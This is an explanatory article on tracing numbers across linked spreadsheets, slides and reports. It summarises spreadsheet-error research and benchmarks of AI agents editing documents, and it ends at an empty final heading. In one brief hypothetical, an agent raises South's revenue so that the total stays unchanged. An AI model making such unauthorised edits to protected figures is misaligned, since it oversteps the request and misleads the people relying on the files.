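# Tracing where each number came from when AI edits several linked documents

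## What it means to trace a number across linked files

Tracing a number means finding its *provenance*, which is its origin and the steps by which it reached the place where someone is now reading it. In office work, a number often starts in a record of a transaction, passes through a spreadsheet, and ends up on a slide or in a report. *Lineage* is the part of provenance that can be drawn as a graph, showing the data and calculations the number depends on. Provenance also includes who typed the number, when, and on whose word, which a graph of cells and formulas leaves out. Auditors and people who maintain financial models have long done this work. Now anyone who asks an AI system to change a spreadsheet and the slides and report built on it in one go has to do it too.

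Suppose a firm sells in two regions and keeps its annual figures in a workbook, a slide deck and a report. In the workbook, North sold 12,400 units at £25 each, for £310,000, and South brought in £190,000. Total revenue was £500,000, up 25% from £400,000 the year before, and North supplied 62% of the total. A slide in the deck has the headline "Revenue up 25% to £500k" above a chart with a bar for each year. In the report, revenue "grew by a quarter to £0.5m", with 62% from North.

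The firm then tells an AI agent that North units were 11,400. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step job by itself, here by opening and changing files.) The workbook should change like this:

| Cell | Item | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | North units | typed | 12,400 | 11,400 |
| B3 | Price per unit | typed | £25 | £25 |
| B4 | North revenue | `=B2*B3` | £310,000 | £285,000 |
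| B5 | South revenue | typed | £190,000 | £190,000 |
| B6 | Total revenue | `=B4+B5` | £500,000 | £475,000 |
| B7 | Prior-year revenue | typed | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| B8 | Growth | `=B6/B7-1` | 25% | 18.75% |
| B9 | North share | `=B4/B6` | 62% | 60% |

Ten figures depend on cell B2. Four are in the workbook, three are on the slide (the percentage, the amount and the height of this year's bar) and three are in the report. Nine of them have to change. The tenth, "£0.5m", is still correct because £475,000 rounds to £0.5m. "A quarter", in the same phrase, becomes false because growth of 18.75% is less than a fifth.

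The North count can change much more before "£0.5m" becomes wrong than before "a quarter" does. With the price and the South figure fixed, "£0.5m" holds for any North count from 10,400 up to just under 14,400, while "a quarter", read to the nearest whole percent, holds only from about 12,320 to 12,480. A text search does not help much either. Searching for "500" finds the slide's headline but neither phrase in the report, because "£0.5m" does not contain "500" and "a quarter" contains no digits.

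An agent that leaves "a quarter" unchanged is *under-editing*, which means failing to update something that the requested change required it to update. *Over-editing* means changing something that the request did not authorise, such as raising South's revenue to £215,000 so that the total stays at £500,000. Everything in the files that the request gives no permission to change is *protected content*, including the South figure, the price and the prior-year total.

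### How a figure gets from one place to another

Inside the workbook, formulas carry figures from cell to cell. B6 contains `=B4+B5`, which makes B4 and B5 its *precedents*, the cells that feed it, and makes B6 a *dependent* of both. This is the best case for tracing a number, because the formula that produces it also contains the addresses of its inputs. Excel can draw arrows along these relationships, one level per click, as Microsoft's *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* explains. The arrows cannot follow references to text boxes, embedded charts or pictures, and they cannot trace PivotTable reports (Excel's summary tables), named constants, or formulas in another workbook that is closed. An add-in called Inquire diagrams links into other worksheets and workbooks, though Microsoft's *See links between cells in Excel for Windows* lists it as available only in certain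 business editions.

A more basic limit is that formulas lead back only to typed cells. The chain from the North share in B9 runs through B4 and ends at B2, which contains 12,400 but doesn't show who counted the units.

Across files, the closest equivalent to a formula is a *live link*, which lets a figure in one file update when its source in another file changes. Between workbooks, the link is a formula that includes the source file's name, such as `=SUM([Budget.xlsx]Annual!C10:C25)`. In a report, the linked item is often a chart. Copying a chart from Excel and pressing Ctrl+V in Word creates a link by default, according to Microsoft's *Insert a chart from an Excel spreadsheet into Word*. The surviving evidence is a pointer to the source file and the values from the last refresh.

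Those values can be old. If somebody changes the workbook while the report is closed, the user has to refresh the chart after reopening the report, according to Microsoft's *Import a chart*. Excel can also be set to neither update links between workbooks nor ask whether to update them, and Microsoft's *Manage workbook links* warns that people using such a workbook will not know that its data is out of date. The same page says Excel has no automatic way to find every link in a workbook, since links can be in chart titles, shapes and defined names as well as in cells. A link to the right file may also bring in the wrong content. When a user inserts a whole workbook into a slide as a linked object, the slide displays whichever worksheet was on top when the workbook was last saved, according to Microsoft's *Insert and update Excel data in PowerPoint*.

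Breaking a link replaces each formula that used it with the formula's current value, and Excel can't undo this. *Excel Tip of the Week 387*, from the English chartered accountants' body ICAEW, calls what remains a hardcoded value. A *hardcoded value* is a constant typed or pasted where a formula or link should be. A 500,000 typed into B6 would be one, but the 12,400 in B2 is not, because an input belongs there.

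Like breaking a link, pasting values permanently removes the formula and keeps the number, but the user does it on purpose and one range at a time. Microsoft's *Replace a formula with its result in Excel* gives the example of an invoice cell that displays 1932.32 but holds 1932.322. After the conversion, the third decimal is the only hint that the figure was once a calculation. Excel also lets a user replace only part of a formula with its value, which is harder to spot because the cell still contains a formula. Somebody who did this to the total could leave B6 as `=310000+B5`, which updates when South's revenue changes but not when North's is corrected. Pasting a chart as a picture leaves even less behind, since the picture contains no data to edit or compare.

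The slide's two bars belong to a native chart, which PowerPoint draws from stored data. Such a chart can hold its own copies of the figures. Two of the five options for pasting an Excel chart embed a copy of the entire workbook in the destination file and break the link to the original. The file format lets a chart's data sit in a separate spreadsheet file or in a spreadsheet embedded in the same document, according to docx4java's *externalData (External Data Relationship)*. It can also cache the last values shown for each series, according to Microsoft's *NumberingCache Class*. The £500,000 may therefore be stored in the original workbook, in the copy inside the deck and in the cache behind the bar. Correcting the original leaves the other two unchanged, and a program that edits the deck's file directly could update the embedded workbook but not the cache.

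An embedded workbook is still useful evidence because it preserves the formulas as they were on the day it was pasted. A reviewer can open it and see that the 500,000 came from 12,400 units, but can't tell from it whether anyone has changed the original since.

Retyping a number in prose preserves the least evidence of where it came from. When someone reads 25% in cell B8 and writes "a quarter" in the report, no pointer, formula or cached value goes with the words. A checker has to work out from the sentence that "a quarter" means year-on-year revenue growth, then look for a cell containing that figure. Rounding weakens the evidence further. "£0.5m" matches any total from £450,000 to just under £550,000, so finding a matching cell does not prove that the writer took the figure from it.

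Agents speed all of this up, and their makers' own pages describe what they can do as of late 2026. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes a case close to the one above, in which a user changes an assumption in Excel and the chart in PowerPoint and the number in the Word memo update too. The files must already be open, according to Anthropic's *Work across apps*. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) says that Cowork runs long jobs across several tools and continues when the user's laptop is off. In November, Microsoft (2026) gave early-access customers a version that splits a complex job among several subagents working in parallel. Daley (2026), in *Less switching, more flow*, describes how Google's Gemini assembles documents, spreadsheets and slides from a user's files, emails and chats. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work creates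 and edits all three kinds of file, and OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* tells users to state what must stay unchanged and to check formulas and charts before relying on the result.

How well a figure can be traced depends on how the agent moves it. Anthropic describes its model, Claude, reading from one open file and writing to another. Unless the agent also builds a link, this amounts to retyping the number, so a "£475k" that reaches a slide this way has no more evidence of its origin than one an analyst typed by hand.

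### Right, consistent, or traceable

Someone checking the three files may want to know whether a figure is right, whether the files agree on it, or whether anyone can show where it came from. It is easy to answer one of these questions and think you have answered another.

Before the correction, the workbook, the slide and the report all gave revenue as £500,000, allowing for rounding. All three were wrong, because the North had sold 11,400 units. The lineage inside the workbook was intact, with each calculated figure leading back through working formulas to typed inputs. But nobody had compared B2 with its *source record*, the document or data entry that the firm accepts as the authority for the figure. For units sold, that might be an entry in the sales ledger.

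An instruction to the agent, such as "North units were 11,400," is someone's assertion and doesn't count as a source record unless the firm treats it as one. If the agent applies it correctly across all three files, the figures will be consistent, but only as reliable as the person who gave the instruction.

Consistency still matters. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out delegated digital work, notes that one assignment may combine an updated workbook, a report and changes to business records, all of which must stay consistent. Figures can agree without being written identically. After the correction, "£475k" on the slide agrees with "£0.5m" in the report when rounded, as 18.75% would with "19%". A checker who compares strings will wrongly flag both pairs. Allowing a 10% margin to avoid this would be worse, because the stale £500k is only about 5%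 away from the correct £475k and would pass.

A figure can also be correct without anyone being able to show where it came from. Suppose the agent types 475,000 into B6, over the formula, and updates the slide and the report to match. Every number a reader sees is correct, but B6 is now a hardcoded value, so the next correction to North units will change B4 and won't reach the total. Whether anyone can later explain the 475,000 depends on the *audit trail*, a time-ordered record of who or what changed each item, its old and new contents, and the evidence for the change.

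A checker can follow the chain in either direction. A *backward check* follows a reported figure back to its source record, which auditors call vouching. For the report's "62%", the checker goes to B9, then to B4 and B6, then to B2, and finally to the ledger outside the workbook, where the entry is 11,400. A *forward check* follows a source record to every place where it should appear. Auditors call this tracing, a narrower meaning than the everyday one.

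Each direction misses things that the other finds. The backward check on "62%" reveals the wrong unit count but misses the bar on the slide, because the checker did not start there. A forward check from the ledger entry should reach the bar if the checker knows it exists, but it would miss a figure that somebody had invented for the report, since no source record leads to it. Software is also more limited in the forward direction. Excel's arrows lead from B2 to its four dependents inside the workbook, but the checker has to read the deck and the report to find the other six.

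## How one wrong cell spreads through linked workbooks

In the example, somebody typed a unit count as 12,400 instead of 11,400, and formulas and retyping spread the error to nine other figures across three files. Researchers who study spreadsheet errors distinguish how often people make errors from how many cells each error spoils. The *cell error rate* measures how often people make errors. It is the share of cells that contain an error, counting each error only in the cell where it arose.

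*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people building spreadsheets made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 participants worked alone on a variety of tasks. Panko does not blame the software, noting that inspections of commercial program code found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines and that people generally make errors in 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions such as writing and calculating.

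The average covers a wide range. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) lists experiments with error rates from 1.0%, for students working in groups of three, to 21%, in a study that counted errors before participants had a chance to correct them. Two of the experiments, by Janvrin and Morrison, measured only the cells that link one spreadsheet to another. Undergraduates got 7% to 17% of those cells wrong, roughly two to four times the overall average. These two experiments date from 1996 and tested only students, but they are the closest in the list to the problem of moving figures between files.

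Panko sorts the errors that make a result wrong into three types. A *mechanical error* is a slip, such as mistyping the unit count or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. A *logic error* is a wrong formula, such as one that computes growth by dividing the increase by this year's revenue instead of last year's. An *omission error* leaves out something that belongs in the model, such as a third sales region.

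Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, cites an experiment in which 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. In another experiment, with a different task, the shares were 44%, 3% and 53%. He attributes the many omissions to the wording of the task, which packed the crew size, the days and the hours per day into two short sentences, so that participants kept leaving one out. In a third set, for which 82 people each drew up an income statement, 41% of the errors were mechanical. The mix evidently depends a great deal on the task. Omissions are awkward to trace because a missing region has no cell for an arrow to start from.

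### From many cells to one result

A low error rate per cell can still make a wrong total likely. Let *e* be the cell error rate and *n* the number of cells that determine a result, including the result's own cell. Each cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. If errors are independent, meaning that an error in one cell makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, all *n* cells are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error among them is therefore

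1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% and 100 cells, the chance that at least one cell is wrong is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With Panko's 3.9% and only 25 cells, it is 1 − 0.961^25, also about 63%. The results match because the error rate times the number of cells is close to 1 in both cases, and for small error rates the chance depends almost entirely on that product. In the example workbook, seven cells (B2 to B8) determine the growth figure, so at 3.9% the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 24%.

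Copied formulas break the independence assumption. If somebody writes a formula for January and copies it across to December, the twelve cells will usually all be right or all be wrong. Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, deal with this by counting unique formulas instead of cells. If the 100 cells contain ten unique formulas, each copied into ten cells, *n* is 10 and, at a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error falls from 63% to just under 10%. This method still assumes that the unique formulas are independent, which fails when one misunderstanding of the business affects several of them.

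The formula describes *compounding*, in which many precedents feed one result, such as the growth figure in B8, and an error in any of them can make it wrong. In *fan-out*, one precedent feeds many dependents. The unit count in B2 has fan-out because figures in all three files depend on it.

An error is counted only where it arises because one wrong cell can make many others wrong. The wrong count in B2 made five of the workbook's eight cells wrong, including B2 itself. Counting that as five errors would make the typist seem less accurate whenever more formulas depended on the wrong cell. It would also distort the compounding calculation, which already allows for errors passing from cell to cell. Within the workbook, one error also needs only one repair, because correcting B2 corrects the other four cells. Figures retyped on the slide and in the report still need their own edits.

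### How many links real workbooks contain

Two public collections give some idea of how long these chains get. The Enron collection contains more than 15,000 spreadsheets from the bankrupt energy company's emails, and EUSES contains about 4,500, mostly from the public web. Jansen (2015), in *Enron versus EUSES*, found links to other workbooks in 11% of the Enron spreadsheets and 1% of those in EUSES. He also counted *transitive precedents*, meaning all the cells a formula depends on, directly or through other cells. The median was three in the Enron set and four in EUSES, but one Enron formula had 22,702.

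Compounding is mild for the median formula, which has three precedents and a 4% chance of an error behind it when the cell error rate is 1%. The extreme counts also need care, because the Enron formula with the most direct precedents, 13,057, looks up a value in a large table and returns the content of only one cell. Jansen also excluded formulas that merely pass on another cell's value, such as `=A1`, from the precedent counts. These made up 35% of the formulas in the Enron set and are a common way to carry a figure from one sheet to the next.

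Finance departments link their files more heavily. In *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments*, McDaid, MacRuairi and colleagues (2011) scanned the shared drives of two organisations. At the first, a government-sector body with about 400 employees, 26% of some 12,000 workbooks had links to other workbooks, and those workbooks averaged 4,270 cells that referred to another file. At the second, a food wholesaler, 17% of workbooks had such links. These figures are probably higher than Enron's because people keep linked files on shared drives, whereas the Enron files were email attachments.

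One of the wholesaler's workbooks, a daily bank report, drew on nine files and fed more than 250 others. One of those had 45 dependents of its own. An error in the bank report could reach any workbook that read the affected cell, and whoever fixed it would have no quick way to find out which ones did. Many links at the wholesaler were effectively broken. One summary file drew on seven others, but one of the seven was missing from its expected location and another no longer had the sheet named in the link. Some links pointed to temporary folders where staff had opened email attachments. McDaid and colleagues acknowledge that many of these links may be leftovers that don't affect current results.

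All of these counts stop at Excel. They show nothing of the figures that people had copied from the workbooks into slides and reports.

### Errors in workbooks that people were using

The 3.9% rate comes from people who were asked to build small spreadsheets, and a workbook that a firm has used for a year has had more chances to be corrected. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) describes an audit of 50 completed workbooks from businesses, a college, a state agency and software firms' websites. The auditors, who were students and recent graduates with several years of Excel experience, ran two checking programs, reviewed the formulas and varied the inputs to see how the results changed.

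Powell and colleagues found 483 errors in 4,855 cells, or 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas. There are about ten times as many cells as errors because they counted every cell an error occupied, including each copy of a faulty formula along a row. Counting each error once, as Panko does, would give about 0.18%, though the total number of formulas would still include all the correct copies. The audit's rate is therefore not directly comparable with the laboratory rate.

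Powell and colleagues then went back over the errors and separated those that gave a wrong result from those that were only poor practice:

| Type of error | Wrong result | Poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Number typed into a formula | 31 | 151 |
| Reference to the wrong cell | 137 | 22 |
| Logic | 89 | 17 |
| Copy and paste | 14 | 3 |
| Reference to a blank cell | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong input | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 281 | 202 |

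Counting only wrong results, the error rate was 0.87% of formulas, about half the original rate. It was not always easy to decide what counted as a wrong result. If an input sheet gave inflation as 4% and a formula used 3.5%, the researchers called it a wrong result, even though 3.5% might have been the correct rate.

Most of the poor practice consists of hardcoded values, like the 310,000 in `=310000+B5`, which do no harm until somebody changes an input. Panko cites an experiment in which students who had typed numbers into formulas made more errors when they later changed the assumptions. People also type over whole formulas. Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company that found this in about 30% of its spreadsheets. Counting today's wrong results therefore misses errors that will appear with the next edit.

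The audit probably missed many errors. The auditors could not question the people who built the workbooks, so they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula. Most errors in the input data were outside their scope, so they would not have flagged the 12,400 in B2. They also spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each workbook, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010).

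Even so, the audit gives good reason to doubt an older estimate that 5.2% of cells in working spreadsheets contain errors. That estimate drew on 43 spreadsheets, 30 of them from a study that counted every "issue" its auditors raised about first drafts. Powell and colleagues calculate that the rate falls to 1.3% without those 30. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, by the same three researchers, warns against uncritically applying laboratory rates to working spreadsheets. For a finished workbook, 1% is therefore a better value to use in the compounding formula than 3.9%.

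However, the error rate varies between workbooks. The auditors found no errors in three of the 50, while another had errors in 28% of its formulas. This variation lowers the average risk. Suppose half of all workbooks had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 2%. The average rate would be 1%, but the average chance of an error among 100 cells would be 43%, rather than the 63% it would be if every workbook had a 1% rate. For the workbooks with errors, the chance would be 87%.

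### A range that stopped five rows short

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper on 20 advanced economies. For 1946 to 2009, it reported average growth of −0.1% a year where public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, compared with 2.8% in the debt band just below. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin exposed an error in the paper. They wrote that the paper was the only evidence on debt and growth in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed that year.

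Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the result from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website. The posted files gave full sources but did not record which series, years and methods the two economists had used. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. Its averages covered rows 30 to 44, but the countries ran to row 49, so Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark were left out. The same error affected the medians and the calculations for a longer period, 1790 to 2009.

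The critics also found a copying error between files. New Zealand's average growth was −7.6% in a country spreadsheet but −7.9% in the summary spreadsheet. New Zealand was one of seven equally weighted countries left in the top debt band, so the error lowered the average by only about 0.04 percentage points, but that was enough to change the published figure from 0.0% to −0.1%.

The critics calculated that the figure should have been 2.2%, and most of the gap came from two choices Reinhart and Rogoff had made rather than from spreadsheet errors. They had left out some early postwar years for three countries, and they had given each country equal weight regardless of how many years it had spent above 90%, so New Zealand's one remaining year counted as much as Britain's 19. Those choices lowered the average from 2.2% to 0.3%, and the missing rows lowered it further to 0.0%.

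Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, admits that rows were missing and calls their effect minor. He defends equal weighting as normal in his field and says the data for the excluded years had unresolved problems. The critics' own figures support him on the size of the spreadsheet error, since the missing rows account for 0.3 of the 2.3 points. By the same figures, the effect was this small partly by luck, because the missing rows would have made a difference of 0.5 points with equal weighting and all the years included.

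### Whether most errors are too small to matter

Many spreadsheet owners could say what Rogoff said, and most of the time they would be right. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) audited 25 workbooks from five organisations and reviewed each suspected error with the workbook's developer. The developers confirmed 117 errors. The researchers corrected each one and measured the change in the most important figure that depended on it. Correcting 47 of the errors left that figure unchanged, and correcting another 47 changed it by less than 10%. The largest error came to more than $110 million, but they conclude that devastating errors are rare. Panko, who is generally more pessimistic, estimates that about 5% of spreadsheets contain "show stopper" errors.

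These results make the 63% much less alarming. Of the 117 errors, 19 (about one in six) changed the figure by 10% or more. If that share held generally, the chance of an error that large among 100 cells, at a rate of 1%, would be about 15%, which is still a substantial risk. The estimate is rough because 44 of the 117 errors came from a single workbook.

The size of an error also depends on where someone measures it. The wrong unit count in the example was 9% too high. It made total revenue 5% too high and the North's share 3% too high, but it made growth 33% too high. Growth is the gap between two totals that are close together, so a small change in one total changes the gap a lot. Powell and colleagues measured each error at one cell inside its own workbook. An owner who finds that total revenue is 5% too high may well accept the error, even though the growth rate in the slide's headline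 is a third too high.

The 47 errors with no effect could still lead to wrong figures later. Often a formula referred to a wrong cell that happened to contain the same value as the right one. Some developers knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but left it alone because its result was correct. Suppose the firm kept separate prices for North and South, both £25, and the formula for North's revenue used South's price. Every figure would be correct until somebody raised South's price to £27, as instructed. North's revenue would then wrongly rise by 8%.

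## What AI editing does to the figures in a file

People made the errors described so far, mostly in cells they were working on. An AI agent can also damage figures it had no reason to touch, and the risk depends on how it edits the file.

One way an agent can edit a file is to rewrite it. The language model behind the agent reads the file's content as text and produces all of it again, with the change included. To correct the North count in a text version of the example workbook, the model would output 11,400 in place of 12,400, but it would also output the £25 price, South's £190,000 and last year's £400,000. Nothing copies those three figures automatically, so they are right in the new file only if the model reproduces them correctly.

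The agent can instead make a targeted edit by running a short program that opens the workbook, puts 11,400 in B2 and saves it. The model still has to pick the right cell, and a program with the wrong range can overwrite a whole column. But South's revenue never passes through the model, so the model can't miscopy it.

When a model rewrites a file, the risk of an error grows with the number of figures in it. Suppose a model miscopies one figure in 10,000, a rate invented for this example. By the compounding formula, rewriting a ledger of 500 amounts once has a 5% chance of changing at least one of them, and rewriting it 20 times has a 63% chance. The formula treats each figure as an independent risk, which poorly describes how models fail.

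### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated editing by AI. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

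One accounting environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. Checking those files directly would have required a correct set for comparison, so the researchers gave the model a second instruction to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Any difference between the merged ledger and the original is damage, because a perfect model would return the original.

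The two instructions make up a round trip. Each goes to a session with no memory of earlier ones, as might happen when colleagues give the same file to an assistant on different days. Other tasks for the same ledger include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the entries by who received the reimbursement. The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and repeated tasks when an environment had fewer than ten tasks.

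For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into parts and compares them with the original to produce a score. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference. The parts have different weights. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%, so a score of 80 does not mean that one figure in five is wrong.

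All 19 models in the experiment lost content, about half of it on average by the end. The models shown here are the three best and two older ones. A large failure is a single round trip that lowered the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
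| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The results varied widely by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python programming was the only field where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on documents written in ordinary language and on specialised formats. Company earnings statements, probably the benchmark's closest match to the report in the example, were among the weak fields.

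In an analysis of GPT-5.2, tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, did more damage than local changes to the text. The ledger task is therefore one of the harder kinds. Correcting one unit count should be safer even if the model rewrites the whole file, although it then has to reproduce everything else.

### Tools, longer files and irrelevant files

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and could only rewrite documents. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. With these tools, scores after 20 interactions were about six points lower on average, whereas they should have been higher if targeted edits protect untouched figures. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-5.2 from 66.1 to 63.4, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 each lost eight or nine points.

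This experiment is weak evidence against targeted edits, because the models often didn't make them. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote files out directly for 49%. GPT-4.1 used code alone for only 10%. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where code would help most. When the models used tools, they also had to process two to five times as much input. The experiment therefore shows that access to tools does not guarantee careful editing, but not how much damage remains when an agent changes one cell through code.

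Longer documents degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20.

Irrelevant files had a similar effect. The accounting environment included a chart of accounts, an expense policy and three other documents that the edits did not require. When the researchers removed such files, GPT-5.4's score after two interactions barely changed, from 94.3 to 94.7, but its score after 20 rose from 71.5 to 77.8. Someone who tries an agent by making one or two edits to a short file, with nothing else open, will therefore see it at its best.

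### Losses that come in jumps

A score of 80.9 after 20 interactions sounds bad, but the loss per interaction looks small. If a model kept the same fraction *r* of the document each time, then

*r*^20 = 0.809, so *r* = 0.809^(1/20) ≈ 0.989

Gemini 3.1 Pro would then retain about 98.9% of the document at each step, Claude Opus 4.6 about 98.4%, and GPT-5.4 about 98.3%. Taken literally, these figures mean that a ledger would lose a little of its content with every edit.

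In the actual runs, most round trips did little or no damage, but a few did a lot, often lowering the score by 10 to 30 points or more at once. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of all damage to these large failures (86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Better models had large failures later and in fewer interactions, but they did not make noticeably fewer small errors.

By a rough calculation, few Gemini 3.1 Pro runs would end near the model's average score of 80.9. The model lost 19.1 points on average. If large failures caused 86% of that loss, they accounted for 16.5 points when averaged over all runs. Only 38% of runs had a large failure, so those runs lost an average of about 43 points to large failures. If the other 2.6 points were spread evenly across all runs, a run with no large failure would score about 97, and a run with one or more would score about 54.

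The chance of a large failure is therefore more useful than the average loss to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a ledger. Gemini 3.1 Pro got through the first round trip without a large failure in 93.5% of its runs, so a short trial would usually go well and reveal little about the twentieth edit. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two interactions, at 91.5 and 91.1, but fell to 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

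The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but made it wrong. Anyone can detect a deleted ledger entry by counting the entries, but a count won't reveal a wrong amount. A wrong amount is also hard to explain afterwards, because the ledger doesn't match the source record and nobody asked for the change.

### What the benchmark leaves open

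Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool. It cautions against treating the simplified tool setup as representative of production systems, which can limit the damage with checking steps and software built for particular kinds of work. It reports losses of roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions for strong models, which matches the five best models in the paper, and an average loss of under 1% for Python. It also notes that "corruption" in the paper did not measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user.

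The point about tools is fair, and the paper had already described its setup as basic. Microsoft's clarification is a good reason to expect less damage from a well-built product. But Microsoft, which sells AI office products, gives no scores for production systems, so its clarification doesn't show how much less damage to expect.

When a round trip scores low, it is unclear from the score whether the split or the merge caused the damage. A bad split can also score high, because a poor edit may be easy to reverse, and a model that returned the ledger untouched both times would score 100. Laban and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by having an AI model classify 12,409 editing steps. They found that models had attempted at least part of the instruction in about 94% of the steps, but only part of it in about one step in six, so some scores may be too high.

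The main experiment used only plain-text documents, so the benchmark doesn't cover Excel formulas, embedded charts or links between files. The newest GPT model it tested dates from March 2026. Newer models may well do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The exact figures will go out of date sooner than the finding that losses come in jumps.

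### Editing workbooks through code

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) comes closer to the example workbook because its agents edit real Excel files, mostly by running commands. Financial experts built complete workbooks from company filings and similar sources, then removed parts or planted errors and asked for a repair. The 321 tasks each involve, on average, 11.8 worksheets and 593.5 changed cells. The earlier *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, drew on 912 questions from Excel forums, which mostly called for isolated changes. Each task in the newer version concerns a single workbook, so the benchmark does not test whether a correction also reaches a slide deck and a report.

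The benchmark scores most tasks in two ways. The first score is the share of target cells (those the task requires the agent to change) that end up with the right value. Side effects elsewhere don't affect this score. The second is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook matches the experts' version, including cells the agent should have left alone. In the example, an agent that corrected the North count but also changed South's revenue could get full marks on the first score and zero on the second.

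Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result of the eight models in the original test:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average cells to change | Target cells right | Tasks with every cell right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 97 | 65.7 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,164.5 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 656.6 | 50.4% | 12.0% |

The other 24 tasks asked for charts. An AI model checked the charts against a list of requirements, and Claude Opus 4.6 met 62.5% of them. Across all four kinds of task, its accuracy was 34.89%.

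The gap between the last two columns shows that a high partial score doesn't mean the whole workbook is likely to be right. An agent can get nine cells in ten right and still deliver a correct financial model only a third of the time. The errors evidently cluster in modelling tasks too, because if each cell had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, practically no workbook with a thousand changes would be completely right.

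One failed task shows how a cluster can arise. Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill six groups of empty cells in a spreadsheet model of a bank. It wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding for book value per share, but pointed them at the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the target cells were correct. Someone tracing one of those cells backward would find a formula with live precedents, and would have to read the row labels to notice that the precedents were wrong. More generally, the most common causes of failure were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change.

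Debugging was hardest because the instructions did not give the location or type of the errors. Hardcoded values were one of the ten types. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these, but got only 39.5% of the target cells right. Agents will therefore often leave people's hardcoded values in place.

The researchers also had people run four commercial spreadsheet assistants by hand on 30 of the more difficult tasks, ten each from modelling, debugging and charts. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, but none of the four beat the leading models in the researchers' own setup. Thirty tasks are too few to rank the products, but enough to show that an Excel add-in doesn't make such tasks easy.

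Newer models had not raised the top score by July 2026. In the launch announcement for its K3 model, Kimi (2026) listed 34.8% for K3, 34.7% for Claude Fable 5, 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those results come from different agent software, so they are not directly comparable with the original ones, and the difference between 34.89% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 does not show that the model got worse. The software can affect the score as much as the model does. GLM-5's accuracy ranged from 8.66% to 15.45% when the researchers ran it in four setups on 50 tasks, although the share of target cells it got right hardly changed.

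### Right values without formulas

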